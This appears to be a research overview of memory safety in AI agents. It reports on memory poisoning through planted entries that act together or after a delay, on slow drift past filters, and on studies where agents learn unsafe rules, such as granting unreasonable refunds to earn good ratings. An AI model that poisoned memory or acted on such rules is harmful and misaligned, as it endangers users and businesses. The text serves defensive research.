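| | Both entries needed | Either entry sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both entries | 1 | 1 |
| Score without the first | 0 | 1 |
| Score without the second | 0 | 1 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
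| Single effects | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Joint effect | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction term | 1 + 1 − 1 = **+1** | 0 + 0 − 1 = **−1** |

Writing out the definitions and regrouping them explains the difference in sign:

$$\Omega_{ij} = \big[s(M) - s(M \setminus \{i\})\big] - \big[s(M \setminus \{j\}) - s(M \setminus \{i,j\})\big]$$

The first bracket is the harm that entry $i$ adds when $j$ is present, and the second is the harm it adds when $j$ is absent. The sachets add harm only alongside the tablets, so the difference is positive. A second copy of the false claim adds harm only when the first is missing, so the difference is negative. If each entry adds the same harm with or without the other, the difference is zero.

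In MemPoison's combined cases, the average joint effect was 0.478 and the average interaction term was +0.176. If every pair had worked like the tablets and sachets, the two figures would have been equal. The planted entries therefore reinforced each other on average, but some caused part of the harm on their own.

Removing the planted entries almost always fixed the answer. When the agent had retrieved every entry that a combined attack needed, it gave the corrupted answer in 86% of tests, and removing those entries cut this to 2%. The rate likewise fell from 37% to 1% for single entries and from 54% to 3% for delayed ones.

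Delayed entries had some effect even before they were triggered. Their average effect was 0.414 in the situation that triggered them and 0.172 in an ordinary one, so a removal test might detect some of them early.

Running the test on every request takes a lot of computation. With $K$ retrieved entries, removing each one takes $K$ extra runs and removing each pair takes another $K(K-1)/2$, for a total of 6 runs with three entries and 55 with ten. Gao and colleagues' removal analysis took about 11 days on four graphics processors, while the main benchmark, with all its defences, took three days. *DriftGuard* (2026) nonetheless aims to measure each retrieved entry's causal effect while the agent is in use. A version that removed entries only one at a time would clear both copies of the paracetamol claim, because removing either copy alone has no effect while the other remains.

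### Is the blind spot structural?

Gao and colleagues argue that write-time filters have a structural blind spot because they must either admit pieces that look harmless or block so many ordinary entries that the memory loses its value.

The consistency check and the combined defences greatly reduced all three kinds of harm, but they reduced harm from single entries the most. The consistency check cut harm from single entries by 89%, harm from entries acting together by 56% and delayed harm by 64%. For the combined defences, the reductions were 91%, 77% and 82%. The model judge was an exception, reducing delayed harm by 75% and harm from single entries by 73%.

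The judge may have done well on delayed entries because many of them can be recognised in advance. A delayed entry in MemPoison is a conditional rule, so its text can specify when it applies, and a judge can check whether the rule would be acceptable then. The peanut butter entry doesn't mention a later occasion, so a judge would have only an ordinary snack to assess.

Combined harm is easier to foresee in principle. The entry about the tablets is harmless on its own, but it is already in memory when the user mentions the sachets. A filter given both entries and the sachets' ingredients could add up the doses. MemPoison's judge had little chance to do this kind of check because it received only a shortened summary of existing memory. The judge was also Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. A current model given the relevant entries would probably do better.

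But some of the reduction in combined harm may be luck. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable filters to keep about 85% of good entries, which means wrongly blocking about 15%. Suppose that a filter can't distinguish the pieces of a combination from good entries, and blocks each one independently with probability $p$. A combination that needs $n$ pieces then gets into memory with probability

$$P(\text{all stored}) = (1-p)^n$$

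With $p = 0.15$ and three pieces, this is about 61%. The filter would stop 39% of the combinations without recognising any of them.

Averaged over the write-time defences, 38.6% of combined cases got past the filter but caused no harm because the agent did not retrieve every piece of the combination. When the researchers let the agent retrieve more entries per request, harm from combined entries rose sharply. An agent that loads its whole memory into every conversation would not have this protection.

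The benchmark also gives little evidence of how many good entries the best defences would block. With the combined defences, accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%, but the defences' write-time rules automatically admitted the ordinary history in those tests.

### Checking an entry with its likely companions

A filter could catch the medicine problem by retrieving entries related to each new one and asking a model judge whether they are all safe together. Checking the new entry with every combination of stored entries soon becomes impractical. If memory holds $n$ entries, a new one forms $n$ pairs with them and $n(n-1)/2$ groups of three. With 500 entries, a single write would require checking 500 pairs and 124,750 groups of three.

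If the filter checks a new entry against only the ten closest stored entries, it has 10 pairs and 45 groups of three to check, however large the memory becomes. The judge could also read all eleven entries at once. Checking only the closest entries would work for the tablets and sachets, since both entries concern the father's medicines. It would probably miss "the tumble dryer runs overnight, when electricity is cheap" and "the smoke alarms are off until the painters finish on Friday", which have little in common. The assistant might still retrieve both when the user asks it to set up the house for the night.

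More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a good entry 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, the entry passes 10 checks with probability $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, and all 55 with probability 33%.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found a similar drawback in tests with real memory entries. They studied a related problem, in which a memory system combines several true facts into one entry that those facts don't fully support. For example, a user may mention a move to Boston and a new job, and the system may store that the user moved because of the job. Liu and Zhao compared each of 400 entries written by memory systems with the passages it cited, then repeated the check with up to 12 related passages from earlier in the history.

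The wider search helped keep good entries. It found support for nearly 60% of those that had looked unsupported, and one model, Gemma-4-31B, then accepted 95.5% of these, up from 58.0%. The search was much less useful for rejecting bad entries. Across the three models tested, the judges still admitted between 59% and 89% of unsupported entries, and two of the models admitted more of them when given the extra passages. Seeing several plausible facts together could make an unjustified link between them harder to reject. When Liu and Zhao asked the judges to check additional true details, the judges could become more likely to reject valid entries.

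These were fairly small open models, and they were judging whether the history supported an entry, not whether several entries are dangerous together. Still, the results are a reason to give the judge a few relevant entries alongside the new one and a specific question, such as whether any medicine appears twice, rather than a long list of related text.

A read-time check runs after the system has chosen which entries to use, so there is no need to guess which ones will be combined. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that a lightweight monitor could predict most rule violations from what an agent had retrieved, before the agent produced an answer. A read-time check has to run on every request, whereas a write-time check runs once per entry.

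Read-time checks suit delayed entries because these entries tend to come up when they matter. In the agent tests in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted entries came up in 94% to 98% of tasks related to their purpose, but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once an entry had come up in a related task, the models acted on it between 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 89% (Gemini 3.1) of the time. These models are newer than most of those in MemPoison, so newer models still need the check. For the visiting children, the check would work only if the parent mentioned the allergy or the system asked about allergies.

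### What happens as memory grows

An AI system is less likely to retrieve a particular combination of entries from a larger memory, because each search returns only a few entries. Gao and colleagues tested this with 50, 200 and 500 stored records, without a filter. With GPT-5, the memory product Mem0 and a search by meaning, combined harm fell from 38.0% at 50 records to 8.1% at 500. Delayed harm fell less, from 50.6% to 32.3%, probably because it requires retrieving only one entry.

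But the number of possible combinations also grows. Fifty entries form 1,225 pairs, while 500 form 124,750. Gao and colleagues planted one attack at a time among unrelated records, so their test could measure only the dilution. *Remembering More, Risking More* involved no attacker and found that violations became more common as the agents accumulated memory. Shuffling the order of past tasks did not remove the effect, so it came from the memory's content rather than its order.

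### Slow drift

Harm can also build up through entries that each make a small change. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The colleague's account, republished by the technology site Stuff, lists four types: poisoning a chain of steps, rewriting the agent's policies, planting an entry that stays inactive until triggered, and slow drift.

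Evaluations that looked at each step separately could miss slow drift and dormant entries, which became apparent only in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour became more worrying, then less so, before the attack took effect. A monitor that became less strict after a quiet period could miss these attacks. The account includes no detection rates, and simulated attacks can't show how common slow drift is in real use.

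No attacker is necessary for drift to cause trouble. Suppose a shopping assistant can order groceries without asking as long as the bill is close to the household's usual amount. It updates that amount from recent bills, and the filter accepts any new figure within 10% of the last one. If the amount starts at $v_0$, then after $n$ updates it can reach

$$v_n = v_0 \times 1.1^n$$

Eight updates can raise the amount an assistant may spend without permission from £80 to £171. Each change is small enough to pass the filter, but together they more than double the limit.

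Comparing each new figure with the original £80 would stop the second 10% rise. It would also block a rise that reflects a real change, such as higher prices or a new baby. The filter could instead ask the user to confirm the amount once the total change exceeds 10%, and measure later changes from the confirmed figure.

Testing for drift also requires following the agent for longer. *MemoryDojo* (2026) checks the agent's actions and answers after each session, because each session starts with the memory left by earlier ones. For the shopping assistant, a test that ended after the first update would show only an £8 increase, which would seem harmless.

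## How do harmless lessons turn into unsafe rules?

The shopping assistant's spending limit became unsafe through a series of small updates, but a single honest lesson can also become an unsafe rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that learn from their own experience. It concludes that legitimate information can become unsafe when a system reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid.

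Harmless lessons turn into unsafe rules in three main ways, none of which requires an attacker. People can state a rule too broadly. An agent can draw a lesson from its successes and leave out the conditions that made them possible. And a fact about a user can make a harmful request look reasonable.

### A rule that covers too much

The rule "mixing two cleaning products gives a stronger cleaner" began with one true observation about washing-up liquid and cleaning vinegar. A cupboard with ten cleaning products contains $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ pairs, and the stored rule covers all of them, although the user tried only one. If another pair is bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner, the entry doesn't distinguish it from the pair that worked.

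Unsafe generalisation happens in cases that a lesson's stored wording covers but where nobody has tried the lesson. The wording has to cover some untried cases, because a lesson that applied only to cases already tried would hardly be worth storing. The manager's remark about closing time, for example, is useful because it applies to Fridays that haven't happened yet. But the wording determines how many untried cases the lesson covers, and people rarely mention conditions that seem obvious to them.

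### When someone else inherits the rule

A rule that suits the person who taught it can be wrong for a colleague who shares the same memory. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many patients a hospital had "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers two. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, but the agent applies the stored definition and answers two again when the correct answer is zero.

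Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions, covering what a word means, how to process data and which steps to follow. They taught each one to an agent running on GPT-4o, then gave the agent up to three related tasks from another user. One of the two agents queried two hospital databases and kept its past solutions in a shared memory. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace and could see everyone's earlier conversations.

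The conventions changed the result in 60% of runs on one hospital database, 71% on the other and 57% in Slack. The agent had completed every task correctly without them. These rates do not measure how often such errors happen in a real office, because the researchers chose conventions that could cause mistakes and paired them with tasks where those mistakes might occur.

They also tested a write-time filter that rewrites each interaction to remove personal preferences and local definitions, and stores nothing if it can't separate them from the useful content. The error rate in Slack fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the filter cleaned the text of each entry but left the program code unchanged, and the agent then copied that code. Even a filter that edited code would struggle to remove a counting procedure, which can shape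 the whole program, whereas a rounding rule may take up a single line.

Users would miss many of these errors. Without the filter, 98% of the failures on one of the databases were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer.

Keeping each person's memory separate would prevent this. Lin and colleagues describe tests with simulated users in which separate stores, or an ownership check on each entry, kept one user's entries from reaching another. Those tests concerned private information, but the same methods would block a colleague's definition of "last year". They would also keep colleagues from benefiting from each other's lessons.

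### Lessons drawn from success

Many agents write their own lessons after completing a task. Success shows that a lesson was useful on that occasion, but Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't justify using the lesson more widely. If the agent selects lessons only by whether they worked, it may drop the constraints and counterexamples that would have limited their use.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how such lessons can affect an agent's safety. They had a programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 real software problems three times and summarise the strategies that helped. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs, with and without those strategies in its input. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from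 0.6% to 20.6%.

In a second experiment, seven models handled 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each model saw six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful. The models made choices that harmed the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases when they had these memories, and did nothing unsafe without them. In one medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. That advice may well satisfy an anxious patient, but the lesson behind it did not include the condition that the patient has no serious injury.

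The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so they also ran a simulation in which a customer-service agent built up its own over 100 rounds. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. In the preceding ten rounds, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Judging by the logs, a single misleading success may be enough to make an agent unsafe, though each safety check used only ten test questions.

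### Unsafe behaviour after harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether lessons from entirely harmless tasks could have the same effect. Their agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four Qwen3 models. The agents collected reusable procedures from ordinary tasks, either 812 on the web or 269 in a simulated home. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests to see how they responded.

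Unsafe behaviour increased for every model on all three safety tests. It rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on 100 harmful browser requests, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23% and Qwen3-32B from 62% to 76%. It rose by 3 to 12 points on 269 dangerous household requests and by 2 to 7 points on a broader set of 657 web cases.

In a second version of the experiment, agents added lessons to memory as they worked. Unsafe behaviour in the simulated home rose sharply early and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps on web tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate on the broader set rose from about 52% to over 55%.

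A harmless lesson can contribute to an unsafe plan. In one case, an agent's memory included advice to find and activate key items, such as lights, before continuing with a task. When asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited this advice and planned to do both.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the problem. All 269 household tasks were safe to carry out, so the agent never needed to refuse one. Lessons from those tasks can describe how to switch something on, but not when to leave it off.

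### True facts that excuse a request

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I clean offices for a living," and later asks how to combine bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner for a tough stain. The assistant may treat this as a professional's question and answer it, although the gas the mixture produces is just as toxic to a professional. A filter that checks statements before they are stored would have no reason to reject the original one, which is true, useful and harmless.

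Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, call this intent legitimation. They built a test, PS-Bench, from ten simulated users' chat histories about everyday subjects such as hobbies, work and plans. They made 750 harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and medical advice. Five memory systems each supplied three memories per request. For comparison, the models also answered with the same prompt but no personal information.

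The table gives the average rate of harmful answers across the eight categories. The last column shows the range across the five memory systems.

| Model | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The average rate of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. A model labeled which answers were harmful, and its labels matched people's on 96.3% of a sample of 160.

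When the researchers reworded harmful requests to fit each user's life, the assistants with memory gave harmful answers most often to a simulated user who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and least often to a user whose conversations were mostly about daily routines.

### Is the lesson really to blame?

Adding memories also lengthens the model's input, and long inputs can weaken performance whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the lessons with extra standing instructions of the same average length. The table shows the rate of unsafe behaviour before the agent had any lessons, with lessons it collected as it worked, and with the extra instructions instead.

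| Model | Browser: before | Browser: lessons | Browser: extra text | Home: before | Home: lessons | Home: extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

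On the browser test, lessons raised the average rate of unsafe responses by 12.2 points, and extra text raised it by 1.4. On the home test, lessons raised it by 6.5 points, and extra text slightly lowered it. Length therefore explains little of the effect. Some individual differences are small, such as Claude's five extra unsafe responses out of 100, but every model had its highest rate with lessons, out of the three conditions, on both tests.

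A general push to finish the task could also make an agent less cautious. The extra text helps to test this, because the published example contains repeated instructions to carry out the plan even if items are missing. The extra text did not have the same effect as the lessons. However, the prompt with lessons also included an instruction to discuss whether to use each lesson and then act, which the published extra text lacks. A stricter test would keep this instruction and replace the lessons with irrelevant ones.

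Changing what the lessons recommend gives stronger evidence that their content matters. Zhao and colleagues had agents collect experience from 50 harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. Memories of carrying out the harmful tasks made later behaviour less safe, while memories of refusing them limited the rise in unsafe behaviour. Both kinds of memory lengthened the agent's input, so length cannot explain why their effects differed.

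Some of the increase may reflect greater competence rather than less caution. Annotators examined cases where adding lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these cases to actions the lessons encouraged, but in up to 39% of household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly corrected the format of the agent's plan. Those agents had previously been safe because they couldn't produce a plan that worked. The annotators had to choose one of three causes for each case, and chance wasn't an option, even though the agents' responses could vary between runs.

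Shao and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about the cause. Before the programming agent had any lessons, its prompt only described it as a helpful coding assistant. Once it had lessons, the prompt also included an instruction to use past strategies for the current task. This instruction, the longer input and the lessons could all have contributed to the fall in refusals. In the customer-service cases, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so the agent had a reason to please the customer apart from its memories.

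PS-Bench gives mixed evidence on whether more memory makes harmful answers more common. When Guo and colleagues added conversations about one theme, such as loneliness or money trouble, the rate of harmful answers rose mainly for requests related to that theme. For unrelated requests, it stayed about the same or fell. This suggests that the match between the memory and the request matters. But retrieving more memories also increased the rate. With GPT-4o-mini and one memory system, it was 25.1% with one memory and 31.2% with ten. The larger set contained both more personal facts and more text, so either could explain the increase.

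### Reminders and examples of refusal

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to rely too much on its memories. Shao and colleagues reminded the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it must decide for itself. The programming agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, the unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

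Guo and colleagues used a more specific reminder. Before answering, the agent looks for memories that could make the request seem acceptable, then adds a warning not to use them as an excuse. With GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from about 29% to about 19% on two memory systems and from 29.7% to 24.1% on a third, where it also made the agent noticeably worse at answering questions about past conversations.

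Guo and colleagues take this as further evidence that personal facts were the main cause. But on two systems the rate fell below the model's 23.1% without memory, so the reminder must have done more than cancel the effect of the memories, probably because it also included instructions to refuse several kinds of harmful request.

Memories of refusals made Zhao and colleagues' agents safer, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. A memory that records only that the agent refused can be as over-general as one that records only that an action worked.

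### Storing conditions with the lesson

A more precise remedy is to store the limits of a lesson alongside it. The cleaning rule could become an entry like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Washing-up liquid and cleaning vinegar together remove limescale |
| Where it worked | The user's bathroom tiles |
| Not tried | Any other products or surfaces |
| Known exception | Never mix bleach with another cleaner |

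Yang and colleagues propose something similar for shared memory. Each entry would record which user and task it came from and where it applies, and the system would check it again before using it for someone else. They also suggest storing a cleaned description of a solution and writing new code each time, so that a convention hidden in the old code isn't copied. They have not tested these ideas.

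Storing failures would help only if the system records the right kind. Half of the memories in Shao and colleagues' 40 cases were failures, and the system that collected lessons during Zhao and colleagues' experiments also learns from failed attempts, yet unsafe behaviour still occurred in both studies. In the customer-service cases, a failure was an interaction with a low satisfaction score, so refusing an unreasonable refund could count as one. The agent would learn from that record to grant the next refund. It would be more useful to record that a refund broke the company's policy even though the customer was pleased.

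Exceptions are also hard to list in advance. A model could add the warning about bleach from its own knowledge, but neither the model nor the user can identify every dangerous pair. Recording what the user tried is easier, because the user already knows that. The system can then treat any other pair as untested, even if nobody listed it as an exception.

Memory software would have to preserve these fields when it merges or shortens entries, and the model would have to use them. In Vahdat and Vaezipoor's tests, the model sometimes disregarded a rule that came with a reason, which could be useful when the rule doesn't fit the case. If the entry names the two original products, the assistant has a reason to stop when it finds bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner in the cupboard. It still has to compare the two pairs of products, and a reasoning audit can check that comparison.

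## How can a reasoning chain reveal an over-general rule?

When a system uses a stored rule to reach an answer, its reasoning chain shows the rule applied to a particular case, so an auditor can check whether the rule fits. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) lists a lesson, drawn from a simulated science environment, that a lighter or other fire source may be necessary to change water's state in outdoor tasks. The lesson sounds reasonable on its own, but applying it to making ice would show that it is too general, because freezing water requires cooling.

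### The cleaning rule as a premise

Written out in full, the chain from the stored cleaning rule to the advice to mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner has five lines:

1. Mixing two cleaning products gives a stronger cleaner (the stored rule).
2. Bleach and the ammonia-based cleaner are two cleaning products (from the conversation).
3. So mixing them gives a stronger cleaner (from lines 1 and 2).
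4. The user wants a stronger cleaner (from the request).
5. So the user should mix them (from lines 3 and 4).

A reasoning audit can use a premise check to test whether lines 1, 2 and 4 are true, and a step check to test whether lines 3 and 5 each follow from the lines they rely on.

Lines 2 and 4 are true. Line 1 is harder because it has two readings:

$$\forall x, y:\ \text{stronger}(x + y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \exists x, y:\ \text{stronger}(x + y)$$

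Line 3 follows only if the rule means that every pair of products makes a stronger cleaner, which is false. If the rule means that some pairs do, it is true, but line 3 doesn't follow, just as "some mushrooms are edible" doesn't show that the next mushroom is edible. An auditor who takes the rule to mean "some" when checking line 1 and "every" when checking line 3 will pass both lines. Rewriting the rule with "some" or "every" before the audit starts prevents this.

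Line 5 is missing a premise on either reading. Wanting a stronger cleaner is a reason to make the mixture only if the mixture is safe, and safety appears nowhere in the chain. The auditor can add the missing premise, "bleach mixed with an ammonia-based cleaner is safe to use", and see that it is false.

### Repairing the rule

Rejecting the advice protects this user, but the system can build the same reasoning chain again unless the memory changes. The table compares three ways to repair the memory, using the example of the cupboard with ten cleaning products, which form 45 possible pairs.

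| Repair | What the system stores | Pairs the rule still covers |
|---|---|---|
| Block the inference | The old rule, and a ban on concluding that these two products should be mixed | 44 |
| Add an exception | The old rule, with "except bleach" | 36 |
| Narrow the rule | "Washing-up liquid and cleaning vinegar together remove limescale" | 1 |

Blocking the inference is the quickest but weakest repair, because the rule still covers bleach and cleaning vinegar, which give off chlorine gas when mixed. The exception for bleach removes all nine pairs that include it, but 36 pairs remain, and nobody has tried 35 of them. Those 35 might include two drain cleaners that react violently with each other.

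Narrowing the rule keeps everything the user observed, but the system can no longer suggest other safe, useful mixtures, so the user may have to teach those separately. For cleaning products, this is a minor drawback. But a rule such as "put the currency next to every amount" would become almost useless if it were narrowed to the one report where the user gave the correction, so adding an exception would be better.

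### How TeachMe checks its premises

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that let users inspect and repair chains like this one. To answer a question, TeachMe turns each possible answer into a statement, so "Can a magnet attract a penny?" becomes "A magnet can attract a penny" and "A magnet cannot attract a penny". For each statement, a language model called Entailer generates a few premises that would support it. TeachMe then queries the model on whether each premise is true and whether the statement follows from the premises. It discards chains that fail either check, scores the rest, and gives the answer with the highest-scoring chain.

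In the penny example, TeachMe first answered that a magnet can attract a penny, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replied that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe accepted the correction but still gave the wrong answer, this time based on the premise that a magnet can attract copper. The user marked that premise as false, and TeachMe stored its opposite, "A magnet cannot attract copper", and answered correctly. When the user later asked about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieved the stored fact and answered correctly on the first try.

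Ai2's *Towards teachable reasoning systems*, an article about the project, traces the original mistake to an over-general belief that metals are magnetic. Correcting only the final answer would have left the model applying that belief to the copper pan. The premises passed the model's own check because it relied on the same false belief that produced them, so the user had to supply the correction.

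Users could also reject a step while accepting its premises. TeachMe once concluded that migrating animals use GPS satellites, because the animals need to find locations and GPS satellites can be used to find locations. Both premises are true, so the user marked the reasoning as bad and added that migrating animals have an internal magnetic compass.

For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five stored facts that share words with it and gives them all to the model as background. For each possible answer, it also makes the model write one chain starting from each retrieved fact, plus one chain with a free choice of premises. A question with four possible answers can therefore produce 24 chains. Requiring these chains stops the model from ignoring what a user taught it, but also creates chains from facts that are irrelevant to the question.

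### What the teaching changed

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first used a program as the teacher. Whenever TeachMe got a practice question wrong, the program stored the key fact from the dataset's own explanation. They then tested TeachMe on new questions without retraining the model. Accuracy rose on two sets of science questions, from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. When the model answered directly, with no reasoning chain, it scored 75.2% and 74.1%, so the taught system was 1.8 points better on each set.

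Eight people from the institute then taught TeachMe. Each spent about 19 minutes correcting its answers to five questions. TeachMe's average accuracy on 26 other questions rose from 38% to 55%. Teaching would probably help less in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked questions that TeachMe struggled with, and the test questions drew on the same five facts as the practice questions.

Some of the newly correct answers rested on bad reasoning. The researchers examined 50 OBQA answers that had changed from wrong to right. The chain used a relevant fact in 28 of them and a remotely related one in 10. In the other 12, TeachMe had retrieved a spurious fact and built an incoherent chain around it. One of these chains contained the statement that some birds and some rabbits live in forests, followed by the correct conclusion that dunes can be made of the same thing as castles.

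Teaching also made some right answers wrong. On the 500 OBQA test questions, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0%, a net gain of 22 answers. Since 74 answers changed from wrong to right, about 52 must have changed from right to wrong. With the human teachers, 41 answers became right and 7 became wrong. In one of the seven, TeachMe had correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe. After teaching, it retrieved the irrelevant fact that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate, and the extra text shifted the scores just enough to change the answer to penguins.

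### What TeachMe leaves open for safety

A mistake about penguins is harmless, but an irrelevant memory entry could change an answer about medicine in the same way. TeachMe had no safety filter, its teachers were honest, and its questions were about science. Its results are therefore evidence that corrections can carry over to new questions, but they provide little evidence about dangerous advice.

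An auditor needs to check some chains whose answers are right, because a false belief can happen to produce a right answer. The simulated teacher stepped in only when TeachMe's answer was wrong, so it left such beliefs uncorrected. The cleaning rule also produces right answers at first, giving good advice about washing-up liquid and vinegar.

Storing a correction doesn't guarantee that the system will use it. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong after teaching. In 27 cases, the necessary fact was in memory but the search missed it. If a system stores the exception "never mix bleach with another cleaner" separately from the cleaning rule, a search could likewise return the rule without the exception. Keeping the exception inside the rule avoids this.

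The premise check can also reject a true premise. In one test, TeachMe retrieved the fact that xylem, a plant tissue, carries water from the roots to the leaves. This fact supported the right answer, but the model scored it as almost certainly false, and a chain for a wrong answer scored higher.

TeachMe also had no way to resolve conflicts between users. The correction about the penny would conflict with what a user in Britain might teach, because the Royal Mint has made most pennies since 1992 from copper-plated steel, which magnets attract. Neither user would be lying, since the statement "A penny is made of copper" is too general. A better repair would record the country and date of the pennies each user meant.

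### Newer checks on individual steps

Later systems state more explicitly which premises each step uses. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a model list the earlier lines that each step relies on, then check the step against only those lines. The method is for mathematics, but the same list would show which parts of an answer depend on a taught rule. In the cleaning example, line 3 depends on the rule directly and line 5 depends on it through line 3, so if the rule is wrong, the chain no longer supports either conclusion.

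*VeriCoT* (2025) looks for missing premises. It translates each step into formal logic and tests whether the step follows from the earlier lines. If those lines neither support nor contradict the step, a model proposes premises from the context or from common sense, and the software drops any that conflict with the earlier lines. This is a promising way to find the gap at line 5. However, the premise "the mixture is safe" would not be dropped, because it conflicts with nothing else in the cleaning chain, so someone still has to check it against what is known about the chemicals.

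Software can also run checks while the model is still reasoning. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a written policy into small programs that each test one rule. At regular points, the system extracts the details those programs need from the unfinished reasoning. If a program finds a violation, the system interrupts the model, reports the error and lets it continue from the earlier point. It holds back any action that would change data until the checks have passed. If the model uses up its five corrections, the system gives no solution.

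On a set of telecom support tasks, this raised the completion rate of Qwen3-30B, a small model, from 32% to 87%. The programs can enforce only what the policy contains. They would stop the bleach advice if someone had written a rule about bleach, but they would not detect that the cleaning rule is too broad.

### Testing a rule before storing it

All of these checks run only when a user asks a real question. A system can instead test a rule when someone teaches it, by generating questions, answering them with the rule temporarily in memory, and inspecting the results. For the cleaning rule, it could generate requests for advice about several pairs of household products and check its recommendations.

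Tang, Gao and colleagues built a full version of this in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), for lessons that agents draw from their own tasks. The system writes each lesson in four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do, what should happen as a result, and how software can check that result. The agent then tries the lesson on 40 test tasks. The lesson should help with eight of them, and the agent could already do another 16. The remaining 16 are designed to break the lesson, and include cases at the edge of its conditions, cases just outside them, and decoys that look similar but call for different behaviour.

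The system stores the lesson only if it meets three conditions:

$$\hat{G} \ge 0.03, \qquad \hat{P}_{\text{fail}} \le 0.05, \qquad \hat{D}_{\text{reg}} \le 0.01$$

Here $\hat{G}$ is the average gain on the tasks where the lesson should help, with scores from 0 to 1. $\hat{P}_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of the 16 challenging tasks on which the lesson lowers the score or has the wrong effect, and $\hat{D}_{\text{reg}}$ is the average damage to tasks the agent could already do. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so in practice the lesson has to pass all 16 challenging tasks.

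One agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The lesson improved scores by 10.4 percentage points where it was meant to help, but failed 3 of the 16 challenges. It went wrong when the user wanted to create a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. The system then limited the lesson to cases where exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. The new version failed none of the 16 challenges and still improved scores by 7.6 points.

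In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. The rejected lessons included 101 that had helped enough on their intended tasks but failed an average of 22.8% of the challenges. A filter that tested lessons only on their intended tasks would have stored them. In the main tests, 3.6% of stored lessons later lowered performance on tasks held back from the selection process. That figure was 10.6% without the challenges and 9.4% when a model judge replaced the software checks.

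The choice of test questions matters a great deal. If only one of the 45 pairs in the cupboard were dangerous, 16 pairs picked at random would include it 36% of the time. A system that picks the pairs most likely to cause trouble would almost certainly try bleach. Tang and colleagues found that with about eight tests per lesson, targeted tests exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as random ones. Passing is still weak evidence that a rule has no rare failures. A rule that goes wrong in 10% of cases would pass 16 independent tests with probability $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%.

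Household advice also lacks the automatic checks that Tang and colleagues relied on, such as checking a database for a booking, so a model would have to judge the answers. Their result with a model judge is a reason for caution, although "mix the bleach with the ammonia-based cleaner" is much easier to judge than the rule that led to it.

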